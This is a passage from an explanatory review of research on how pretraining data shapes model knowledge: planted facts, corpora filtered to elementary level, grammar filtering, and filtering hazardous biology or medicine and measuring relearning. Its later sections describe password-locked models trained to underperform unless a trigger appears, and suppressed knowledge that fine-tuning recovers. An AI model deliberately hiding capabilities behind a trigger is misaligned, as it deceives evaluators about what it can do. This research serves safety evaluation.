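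Lee and colleagues planted 12 real computer science papers, 12 US court opinions and 12 medical case reports. All were published after OLMo 2's knowledge cutoff, and a search of its pretraining corpus found no matches. A language model rewrote each document as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. Lee and colleagues then continued training OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for 100 steps, inserting text from the originals or the rewrites at every step. The total amount of inserted text was the same in each condition, so including rewrites meant fewer repetitions of the originals.

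The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model in the version closest to ordinary pretraining, which resumed the original run using that run's data and settings. Factual questions ask for something a document states, and inference questions require the model to work something out from it. The last column is the log probability of the exact answer to a factual prompt, and values closer to zero are better.

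| Inserted text | Factual questions, multiple choice | Inference questions, multiple choice | Exact factual answer, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

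Auxiliary views helped even with facts stated in the originals, although the views contained the exact answers less often. The benefit did not depend on having a strong model write the views. In the main experiments, the benefit was small at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

The last row also shows that the choice of measure matters. The model trained only on auxiliary views picked the right answer most often, but it gave the exact wording a lower probability than the model trained only on the originals did. An algorithm that controlled frequency by exact wording would have rated the first model's knowledge lower.

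Lee and colleagues also try to explain why rewording helped so much in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies but gave no lasting advantage in Chang and colleagues' experiment. In a smaller test with six documents and a batch size of 64, the 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 exposures to the originals and then got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, the originals did nearly as well as the paraphrases on inference questions, probably because each step contained more ordinary text, which prevented overfitting. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96 and Chang and colleagues used 2,048, so batch size may explain part of the disagreement. But the biography models trained from scratch for hundreds of passes on text in a fixed order, and Lee and colleagues did not vary these conditions.

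### Invented categories in children's stories

A category supports more inferences than a single fact does. Someone who learns that aeroplanes are fast can apply this to red aeroplanes but should hesitate over ones with broken engines. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested whether a small model learns to make such distinctions. The researchers invented "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast, and inserted stories about them every 100 samples in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then trained 68-million-parameter models from scratch. Because TinyStories is itself synthetic, this experiment comes closer to using a fully controlled corpus than the others in this section.

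Each model saw the categories described in a different way. One set of stories only repeated that valins are poor, another described exceptions, another linked the property to circumstances such as a flood or a prize, and a mixture combined all the types. Mun and colleagues then compared the probability of "poor" after different openings. For instance, it should be higher after "The valins with no coins are" than after "The valins are", and lower after "The valins with a lot of coins are" than after "The short valins are".

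The mixture scored highest overall, with 51% of these comparisons in the right order, against 47% for repetition and 41% for exceptions. The differences were larger on individual comparisons. After repetition alone, the models kept the association in 90% of cases when an irrelevant word such as "short" was added, but strengthened it in only 3% of cases when the context should have made it stronger. After stories about circumstances, they kept it in 35% of cases and strengthened it in 62%.

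These results support the view that the kind of text matters as well as the amount, but the wording of the test sentences makes them harder to interpret. All the models did badly at ranking "The valins with a lot of coins are poor" above "The rich valins are poor", succeeding at most 13% of the time. In the second sentence, "valins" comes directly before "are poor", as it does in many of the training stories, so the models may have responded to the familiar sequence rather than the meaning. This would also help them rank the sentence about "short valins" above the one about valins with many coins, which they did at least 86% of the time.

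Mun and colleagues also removed "poor" and "fast" from the original stories. This ensured that the models learned the associations from the inserted text, but left little other evidence of what the words mean. If the training data describes no one else as "poor", a model may not connect the word with money.

### New facts, unknown skills

In an ordinary corpus, by contrast, researchers know that the planted fact is new, but they don't know what skills the model has already learned for recalling and using it. Real biographies may have helped it, as celebrity biographies helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models, and websites full of questions may have taught it how to answer. Real knowledge can also help a model predict an invented passage. For example, one of the test sentences about the Martian government ends with the names of two of Jupiter's moons, which a model could partly guess from astronomy.

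Researchers can measure some of this contribution by training a second model without the planted text. Bordt and Pawelczyk added 500,000 arithmetic problems to their corpus and tested models on new one-step problems, with three worked examples in the prompt. The model trained with the planted problems solved 99.6%, and the model trained without them solved 39.2%, compared with 4.3% for random guessing. The second model had therefore learned some of the skill from ordinary text, and only the difference between the two models is due to the planted problems.

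The passages that Wei and colleagues left out at random could serve a similar purpose within a single model. Researchers could fine-tune the model on questions about some of the planted people, then test it on others whose biographies had appeared either 16 times or never. Any improvement on people who never appeared would come from better guessing or familiarity with the questions, and any further improvement on people who appeared 16 times would come from stored facts. This would show that fine-tuning had elicited those facts, but not whether it had also taught the model how to recall them.

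## Models trained on a deliberately limited body of text

Researchers can control a model's skills as well as its facts by restricting its entire training text. Li and colleagues trained LittleLearner only on text suited to American elementary schools, which end with Grade 5, at about age 11. Unlike a knowledge cutoff, this restriction also excludes centuries-old mathematics. If LittleLearner learned to solve Grade 8 algebra during later training, it would be hard to argue that it had already learned this from the web.

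### Filtering the web down to elementary school

Li and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The table lists their filters in order, each with an example of a page it removed.

| Filter | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word difficulty | Pages where more than 5% of the words are ones people usually learn after age 12 | An article on neurotransmitters |
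| Fast classifier | Pages it rates above elementary level | A question about cooling home-brewed beer |
| Slower, stronger classifier | Further pages it rates above that level | A news article about children who put Lego up their noses |
| Notation | Pages with algebraic equations, exponents, roots or calculus symbols | A physics exercise about a police car chasing a speeder |
| Telltale words | Pages with words that are much more common in advanced text | An announcement for Darwin Day |

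The classifiers needed labelled examples to learn from. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the school level of a sample of pages, and Li and colleagues trained the classifiers on its judgements. Having Gemini label the whole collection would have cost about $46 million. For the last filter, they scored each word w by comparing its frequency in the two groups of pages:

score(w) = log₂ [rate in advanced pages / rate in elementary pages]

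A word with a score of 3 is eight times as common in advanced pages. The finished corpus, LittleCurriculum, has 88 billion tokens.

To check for leakage, Li and colleagues ran the filters on texts with known grade levels. On a benchmark of 460 passages from textbooks and recommended reading, the filters kept none of the passages above Grade 5, but they also rejected about 65% of the elementary ones. The researchers had used this benchmark while building the filters, so WeeBit, an independent collection of graded articles, is a better test. The filters kept 2.48% of its 6,000 more advanced passages. About half of the passages kept were leftover fragments of web pages, and many others were simple stories. Only three clearly contained concepts beyond elementary school: fractions, the exterior angles of polygons and negative temperatures. Even this count may be too high, since the elementary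 standards include adding fractions.

The researchers also searched the corpus for 126 technical phrases, such as "kinetic energy", and found at least one in 0.09% of passages. If those passages are of average length, they contain about 80 million tokens, spread over many subjects. The search would miss concepts explained in other words. The last phase of pretraining is another possible source of leakage, because about 9% of its text was exercises and instructions that Gemini had rewritten for elementary level.

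### LittleLearner and its unfiltered twin

Li and colleagues trained a comparison model with 5 billion parameters, the same size as LittleLearner, in the same way but on 88 billion tokens of unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the comparison model described a thought experiment from 1935, while LittleLearner answered that it is a cat with two faces. On science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, LittleLearner did much worse on topics taught after Grade 5 than on earlier topics, while the comparison model did about equally well on both.

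LittleLearner predicts elementary text better than its twin, at 0.536 bits per byte compared with the twin's 0.644, according to the twin's model card.

In mathematics, the gap between LittleLearner and the twin widened gradually with each grade. The researchers gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem on MathCAMPS, a set of generated problems matched to American grade-level standards. LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as the twin according to the paper's main text, and about two-thirds as many according to its appendix. Both models' scores had almost stopped rising after about 100 attempts, so Li and colleagues conclude that LittleLearner lacks the ability rather than merely failing to express it. By either figure, LittleLearner's score was still well above zero, though some of its successes may be lucky guesses at short numerical answers.

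### Attempts to go beyond elementary school

Li and colleagues first tried larger models, training LittleLearner with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Larger models did much better on elementary problems and somewhat better on problems from Grades 6 and 7, many of which still rely on elementary arithmetic. Size made almost no difference on Grade 8 problems. The smallest LittleLearner beat its twin on elementary problems, perhaps because it used none of its limited capacity for advanced material.

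With three worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 34.0% to 36.8% on elementary problems but stayed at about 6% on harder ones. The model did imitate the examples. When they contained only equations, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell to 17.0% on elementary problems and 1.6% on harder ones. Adding step-by-step explanations of the method in elementary vocabulary had no effect.

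In the third attempt, Li and colleagues gave LittleLearner supervised fine-tuning on elementary word problems and reading exercises, then used reinforcement learning to train one copy on elementary questions and another on questions from all grades. Both copies improved substantially on elementary problems but only slightly on harder ones. The copy trained on all grades did no better on the harder problems than the copy trained only on elementary questions.

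The twin improved considerably on the harder problems after reinforcement learning on the same questions from all grades. This rules out the possibility that the training was too weak to teach any model harder mathematics, so the difference must come from what the models had learned beforehand. Their supervised fine-tuning also differed, because the twin's data was unfiltered, but that stage used only about 46 million tokens, roughly one for every 1,900 in pretraining, so the pretraining text is the more likely cause.

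The comparison establishes that prior knowledge mattered, but not how it helped. Reinforcement learning may have elicited mathematics that the twin had already learned from the web, or the twin may have learned new methods more easily because it knew more of the background.

### How firm the limit is

The training may have prevented LittleLearner from learning harder mathematics. Reinforcement learning ran in segments of 150 to 300 steps, and between segments Li and colleagues selected problems that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, LittleLearner solved only about 6% of the harder problems on a single attempt, so the selection probably excluded many of them. The copy trained on all grades may therefore have practised mostly on the easier questions, which would help to explain why it did no better. Longer training might also have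 helped, as it did on Sun and colleagues' robot puzzles.

Li and colleagues also did not train the model on textbooks or worked solutions for Grades 6 to 8, which is the most obvious way to teach the missing material. LittleLearner's supervised fine-tuning covered only elementary material, and reinforcement learning provides no worked solutions. Their result is therefore evidence about what reinforcement learning can add to a model that starts with limited knowledge. It does not show that fine-tuning in general cannot teach new mathematics.

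The models are small by current standards, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning from examples in the prompt may work better in larger ones. The released chat version of LittleLearner is unreliable even on elementary problems. According to its model card, it solves 31.4% in one attempt and 78.7% within 64. The twin is also weak. Among smaller, 2-billion-parameter versions, the twin solved 4.6% of the harder problems in one attempt, and LittleLearner solved 1.1%. When the researchers split numbers into single digits, these figures rose to 10.3% and 1.8%.

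The filters removed difficult writing as well as advanced concepts. For example, they rejected an article about why children put Lego up their noses, though understanding it requires no advanced science. In testing, the elementary passages they rejected had a median length of 205 words, compared with 115 for those they kept, and had longer sentences. LittleLearner may therefore have been trained on fewer long explanations and less formal reasoning.

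The elementary and harder problems have almost the same readability scores, so the wording of the test questions does not explain the gap. Notation may explain part of it. On one set of Grade 7 problems, LittleLearner did worse when the problems were written as bare arithmetic than as stories, while the twin did about equally well on both. To separate the effects of concepts and style, researchers could train a third model on advanced material rewritten in elementary language.

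### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

LittleCurriculum excludes almost everything above a certain level. Experiments with much narrower filters have produced nearly the opposite result. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed every sentence containing a chosen grammatical construction from a Wikipedia corpus, trained a model on the rest, and tested it on the missing construction (*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*).

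One filter removed every sentence with a subject like the one in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the verb must agree with "sketch" although "lights" is closer. These sentences made up 18.5% of the total. The model could still learn from simpler subjects that verbs agree with nouns, and from the objects of sentences that phrases like "of lights" can follow a noun. It passed a test item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with "don't", so guessing would score 50%.

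Patil and colleagues built 15 such filters and trained 160 models with about 67 million parameters each. They measured

change in accuracy = accuracy with the filtered corpus − accuracy with the full corpus

Averaged over the filters, the transformers' accuracy on the missing constructions fell by only 4.6 percentage points, from about 73% to 69%. For LSTMs, an older type of network, it fell by 5.4 points. The two types differed more on individual constructions. On sentences like the one about the sketch, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the transformers and 23.2 points for the LSTMs.

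The average includes constructions that the models never learned. With the full corpus, the transformers scored only 39% on sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", so the lack of a drop after filtering doesn't show that they inferred the rule. Accuracy on other constructions depended heavily on direct examples. Removing sentences like "Only Bill would ever complain", which made up fewer than one in a thousand, reduced accuracy on one test from 92% to 63%.

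In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) used corpora of 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, which are closer to what young children hear. They removed all direct examples of several constructions, then made a second version with examples restored at their natural rate. One test checked whether a model prefers "The boy said the girl likes herself" to the same sentence with "himself". With 50 million words, transformers scored 65% without direct examples and 62% with them. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 43%, so the transformers were not relying only on short sequences of words.

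The results for yes/no questions are weaker. The transformers had to prefer "Will the man who did read the book leave?" to a version that moves the wrong verb to the front. They scored 54% with or without direct examples, and the four-word model scored 57%. Restoring the examples made little difference, but the transformers had hardly learned the rule in either case. Direct examples were also rare in the original text, at about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for words like "herself".

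### Finding the evidence that remains

Patil and colleagues showed that the remaining text must contain useful evidence, but they didn't identify which sentences supplied it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for those sentences using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's preferences would change if a given training sentence had more or less weight in training. For each of the same 15 constructions, they set aside the direct examples and selected the 60,000 most influential sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) from the rest.

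They then retrained the models without those sentences. For every construction and in all five models, accuracy fell more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. For one construction, the influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." This sentence is much simpler than the test sentences, in which a relative clause separates "themselves" from the noun it refers to, but it helps models learn the same kind of agreement.

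Dai and colleagues reused Patil and colleagues' filters and did not check the selected sentences by hand, so a few may be direct examples that the filters missed. They also chose the influential text using some of the test sentences and measured the effect using others built from the same templates, so the damage may partly concern those templates rather than the grammatical rule in general.

Indirect evidence seems to work better for learning that a grammatical form is possible than for learning that it is not. English speakers say "She made him laugh" but not "She laughed him." One theory is that children learn to avoid the second form by repeatedly hearing the first in its place. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) tested this theory by removing sentences like "She made him laugh" from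 the training text, one verb at a time. As a control, they removed an equal number of other sentences containing the same verb.

Removing the "made him laugh" sentences made "She laughed him" less likely, the opposite of what the theory would predict. The models had apparently learned from verbs such as "boil" that the two forms go together, since people say both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil." A weak effect in the predicted direction appeared only when the researchers removed sentences like "made him laugh" and "got the water to boil" for all verbs.

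### Facts pieced together from separate documents

Models can also infer facts that no single training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". No document identified City 50337 as Paris, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the model could often answer questions about which city it was, what country it was in and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning.

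In other tasks, models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them. However, performance was unreliable, and the model failed completely on some functions. When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model failed to identify the places. This suggests that the trained model had inferred the places' identities during training, rather than recalling individual distances and combining them at test time.

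Related experiments study how models use facts in ways they were not trained to. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on written descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German, and then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses the finding that models learn more from a source whose claims fit other training examples, and suggests that they infer how reliable the source is.

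Treutlein and colleagues warn that a developer could delete every statement of a hazardous fact from training text but leave evidence, for example in standard laboratory protocols, that lets a model infer the fact. Their experiments make this plausible but do not demonstrate it, because they fine-tuned models on thousands of documents that all bore on the same few hidden facts. GPT-3.5 had also already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it.

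### When removing text removes knowledge

The grammar models and GPT-3.5 succeeded when they could build the missing knowledge from familiar parts. LittleLearner had fewer such parts for Grade 8 mathematics because its filters removed related ideas and notation along with the topic. This also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning could extend reasoning to school problems once these made up 1% of the pretraining text. The tests also differ, since a model can pass a grammar item by slightly preferring one of two sentences but must give a complete answer to a maths problem.

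Removing texts from a training corpus does not guarantee that a model lacks the knowledge in them. If a model has already inferred the rule for a grammatical construction missing from its training text, fine-tuning on examples of that construction may only elicit the rule. Researchers who judge what the model knew from the corpus alone would then mistake the improvement for new learning.

Researchers can reduce this risk by testing the filtered model before fine-tuning and comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. They could also remove the indirect evidence, as Dai and colleagues did, but finding and checking it takes a lot of compute. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to validate their method. This training took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though each model had only 67 million parameters.

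## Removing one subject from pretraining and measuring the cost of teaching it back

Researchers can check how much a filtered model lacks by fine-tuning it on texts about the missing subject and recording how much data or how many training steps it needs to reach a reference level. That level is usually set by an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered corpus. A model that lacks the knowledge should need far more text than one that has it but rarely shows it.

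### Filtering out one area of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed text about an area of biology with potential for misuse from the training data, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot stop other people from fine-tuning it. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions.

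The full filter has two stages. A program searches each document for technical terms from a list and keeps every document with fewer than two of them. A small classifier then determines which of the other documents to remove. The first stage kept more than 90% of documents, so the classifier had few to process, and filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The strong filter removes every document the term list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The weak filter uses the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. In a test on labelled documents, the term list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else, so the strong filter also removed a good deal of harmless text.

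Filtering largely preserved general ability. On four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strongly filtered model 55.5% and the weakly filtered model 57.9%. Almost all of the weakly filtered model's lead came from a single reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

### When an ignorant model looks informed

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of the removed subject with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model that has learned shortcuts like this can therefore score above chance on a subject that was absent from its training data.

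To find the questions with shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. All three models chose the correct answer for 405 questions, while three independent guessers would all be right on about 20. The researchers set those 405 questions aside, which left 868.

They also scored 1,076 of the questions without showing the model the answer options, so it could no longer compare them. They measured the probability the model gave each option as an answer to the question, adjusted for length, and took the most probable one as the model's choice.

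| Questions about the removed subject | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, multiple choice | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| With known shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Without known shortcuts | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The filtered models' scores on the full test suggest some knowledge of the subject, but the same models did no better than chance when the researchers scored the options separately. Their 34–35% on questions without known shortcuts may come from subtler shortcuts or from some remaining knowledge. Separate scoring might miss that knowledge, since even the unfiltered model reached only 36% on that measure.

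In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of deliberately false statements about the subject to the last phase of training, hoping to make the filtered models harder to teach. The models' scores often rose instead. False statements should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary and helped them exploit shortcuts.

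The test could also have understated the filtered models' knowledge if the filter had removed many multiple-choice questions from their training data. To check, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any related to the target subject. Both models' scores rose by about two percentage points, so the gap between them remained.

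### Teaching the biology back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the removed subject. The filtered models performed worse on the subject than the unfiltered model throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, about 300 million tokens. The researchers also tested models that were pretrained on the unfiltered corpus and then given safeguards. The main safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes text on the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with these safeguards.

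The two groups differed even more clearly after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which quickly restored the safeguarded models' scores but did not improve the filtered models' scores. The articles did not contain the answers, so the safeguarded models must already have stored them. The filtered models showed no sign of hidden knowledge that further training could bring out.

The filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The filter had removed specific facts but left the models enough general biology and reading skill to understand them. This limits filtering as a safeguard, because a model connected to a search engine may be able to look up what it never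 learned.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of each model's pretraining data, is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a short fine-tuning job could probably run a longer one, but the researchers expect good text on the subject to be harder to obtain than computing power. They also doubt that filtering works as well for general tendencies, such as toxic language, as for precise facts found in a small share of documents. They tested another group's model, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found it only slightly harder than an unfiltered model to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests.

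### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026) show in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that removing whole documents to filter out medicine leaves some medical text in the corpus and discards a lot of other text. Only 23% of the educational web pages in their corpus contained no medical tokens, which means a document filter keeps many pages that still teach some medicine. Even short passages can matter, as OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. In the pages that Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged as medical, only half of the tokens were medical.

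Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not, and tried two ways of using the labels. With masking, the model reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its predictions of them. Removal also ignores those predictions, and replaces each medical token with a placeholder so that the model never sees it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

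They first measured how far filtering had set the models back, before any relearning. The measure uses loss, which is lower the better a model predicts a text:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

To estimate the denominator, they trained unfiltered models of several sizes and interpolated between their results. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal after less than 1/7,000 of the training compute. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a chat version of the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

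Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began masking 40% of the way through pretraining, the slowdown was about ten times smaller.

To measure how much text relearning takes, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched that of the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed about nine times as much text as the one trained with document filtering, and the masked model needed twice as much. These differences are much smaller than the gap between the 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns. One reason is that loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in pretraining compute. Another is that models learn medicine more efficiently from medical papers than from a general web corpus.

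Linear probes separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in token-filtered models as in unfiltered ones, particularly at larger sizes. But in small token-filtered models, probes were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A probe's success at detecting a subject is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about it.

### Limiting what a model learns during pretraining

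Filtering gives a model no direct signal about the removed subject, and the model may still learn some of it from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) counteracts this by using some of the removed documents. It filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus by tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, it took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of these documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

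The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token removal | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

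At the larger size, the model trained with DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens to relearn the subject as the one trained with document filtering. DETER hurt performance on biology questions somewhat more than document filtering did, but less than token removal did. Even so, every model eventually matched the unfiltered one, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data.

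Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, train the model on text about the subject but control where it stores what it learns. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of each layer for the subject. Documents labelled as being about the subject can change only that part, which the researchers set to zero when training ends.

The method is meant for corpora with imperfect labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part of the model, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories had apparently also gone into the reserved part.

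They also trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model with the weak filter caught up with the unfiltered model after 85 million tokens of biology text. Strict filtering and selective gradient masking both raised this to 92 million. A model that had learned biology and then gone through unlearning needed only 13 million. Selective gradient masking also reduced general ability by about as much as losing 5% of the training compute would, which may partly explain why that model needed more biology text to catch up.

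### What relearning cost counts

Relearning costs from different studies are hard to compare because each study sets its own finishing line.

| Study | Reference level | Text a document-filtered model needed |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Unfiltered model's score on questions | More than 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia biology | 85–92 million tokens |
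| Glarou and Jaggi | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |

The last figure corresponds to roughly 75,000 words, far too few to teach a model medicine. A likely explanation is that the unfiltered model had learned mainly from web pages, so a filtered model could match its loss on medical papers by picking up their style and common vocabulary. Results on medical questions also suggest that matching the loss does not restore all the knowledge. Long after the larger DETER models had matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, they still did worse on these questions than the document-filtered models.

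Style matters much less in the Wikipedia experiment, because the filtered models had already been trained on millions of articles in the same style. The corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered models needed 62–67% of that amount to catch up. This is close to what one would expect if they had to learn most of the subject from scratch.

Adjacent knowledge probably explains part of the remaining third. A model that has read about chemistry and medicine already knows many of the terms and ideas in a biology article, so it has less to learn. The strict filter removed this help, and relearning took 92 million tokens instead of 85 million. The difference is small and may have another cause, since medical articles also contain some biology. Still, a filtered model may catch up quickly because it knows neighbouring subjects well, even if it has never read about the target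 subject.

Slow relearning can also be a misleading sign of missing knowledge. The DETER model needed 20 times as much text as the document-filtered model, though both had learned from the same filtered corpus. Some of the difference may be knowledge that the document-filtered model had picked up from the remaining text and DETER had erased. The rest would be text needed to undo active suppression, not to replace missing knowledge. Relearning speed also depends on how a model's weights are represented. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that changing this representation could make the filtered model's slower relearning disappear or even reverse, without changing what either model had learned.

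Whether larger models relearn a removed subject more easily depends on how the effort is measured. Between the smallest and largest document-filtered models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, the number of tokens needed for relearning fell slightly, but the compute rose about sevenfold because larger models use more compute per token. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell about twelvefold. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the total compute for full recovery rose with model size.

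The amount of text a model needs to learn the removed subject is therefore most informative when the models compared are the same size and are fine-tuned on the same text towards the same reference level. In the Wikipedia experiment, models that had never read the biology articles needed at least 85 million tokens to catch up, so a model of unknown history that caught up after 13 million would very probably have known biology already. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the unlearned model needed about two-thirds as much text as the document-filtered one, which is too small a difference to show whether a model had once learned the subject.

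## Never learned or learned and then suppressed

A model may fail questions on a subject because it never learned the subject or because later training suppressed what it had learned, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. To test whether a diagnostic can, researchers need two models of the same design that fail in the same way, one trained without the subject and one trained on it before having that knowledge suppressed. Recovery after fine-tuning counts as evidence of hidden knowledge only if the same fine-tuning does much less for the model that never learned the subject.

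Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, pretrained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model improved much faster.

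The copying itself might have made that model learn faster. To check, Lee and colleagues trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same English-only model. This network learned Korean about as fast as the English-only model did, so the faster learning must have come from the weights that the bilingual model had kept. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

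This result is a problem for pass@k, which depends only on a model's output probabilities. Pass@k would be nearly the same for both models before fine-tuning, even though one had been trained on a billion tokens of Korean. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, based on a much smaller network. Suppression can leave a useful signal just below the threshold at which it affects the output. A small change to the weights then partly exposes the signal, but nobody has shown that this happens in language models.

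### Locking a capability behind a password

To judge whether fine-tuning has restored everything, researchers also need to know how well the suppressed model can still perform. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models by fine-tuning a capable model on a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. These models answer badly by default, but researchers can measure what they are able to do by adding the password to the prompt.

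On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised the locked model above Llama-7B's own level but often left it far below the score it reached with the password, however many answers the researchers used.

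Greenblatt and colleagues compared the restored models with the password ceiling, not with a twin that had never learned the task. The weak model is a rough control. Before using it, they had fine-tuned it on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, or about 380 in programming, and it still performed poorly. So some models cannot learn to program from so few examples. But the weak model was also much smaller, so it is a poor match.

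Fine-tuning models on one category or difficulty level of maths problems also restored their performance on the others, and the recovery transferred between maths and programming. This usually held even when each subject had its own password, though results on MMLU varied by subject.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming without any example answers, but it did worse in maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model so poor that correct solutions rarely came up. When the locked model produced random tokens by default, training had nothing to reward. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their hardest word problems. Their model may have lacked the skill, whereas the password-locked model certainly had it, so an evaluator cannot tell from a failed run of reinforcement learning whether a model never learned a skill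 or learned it and then suppressed it.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

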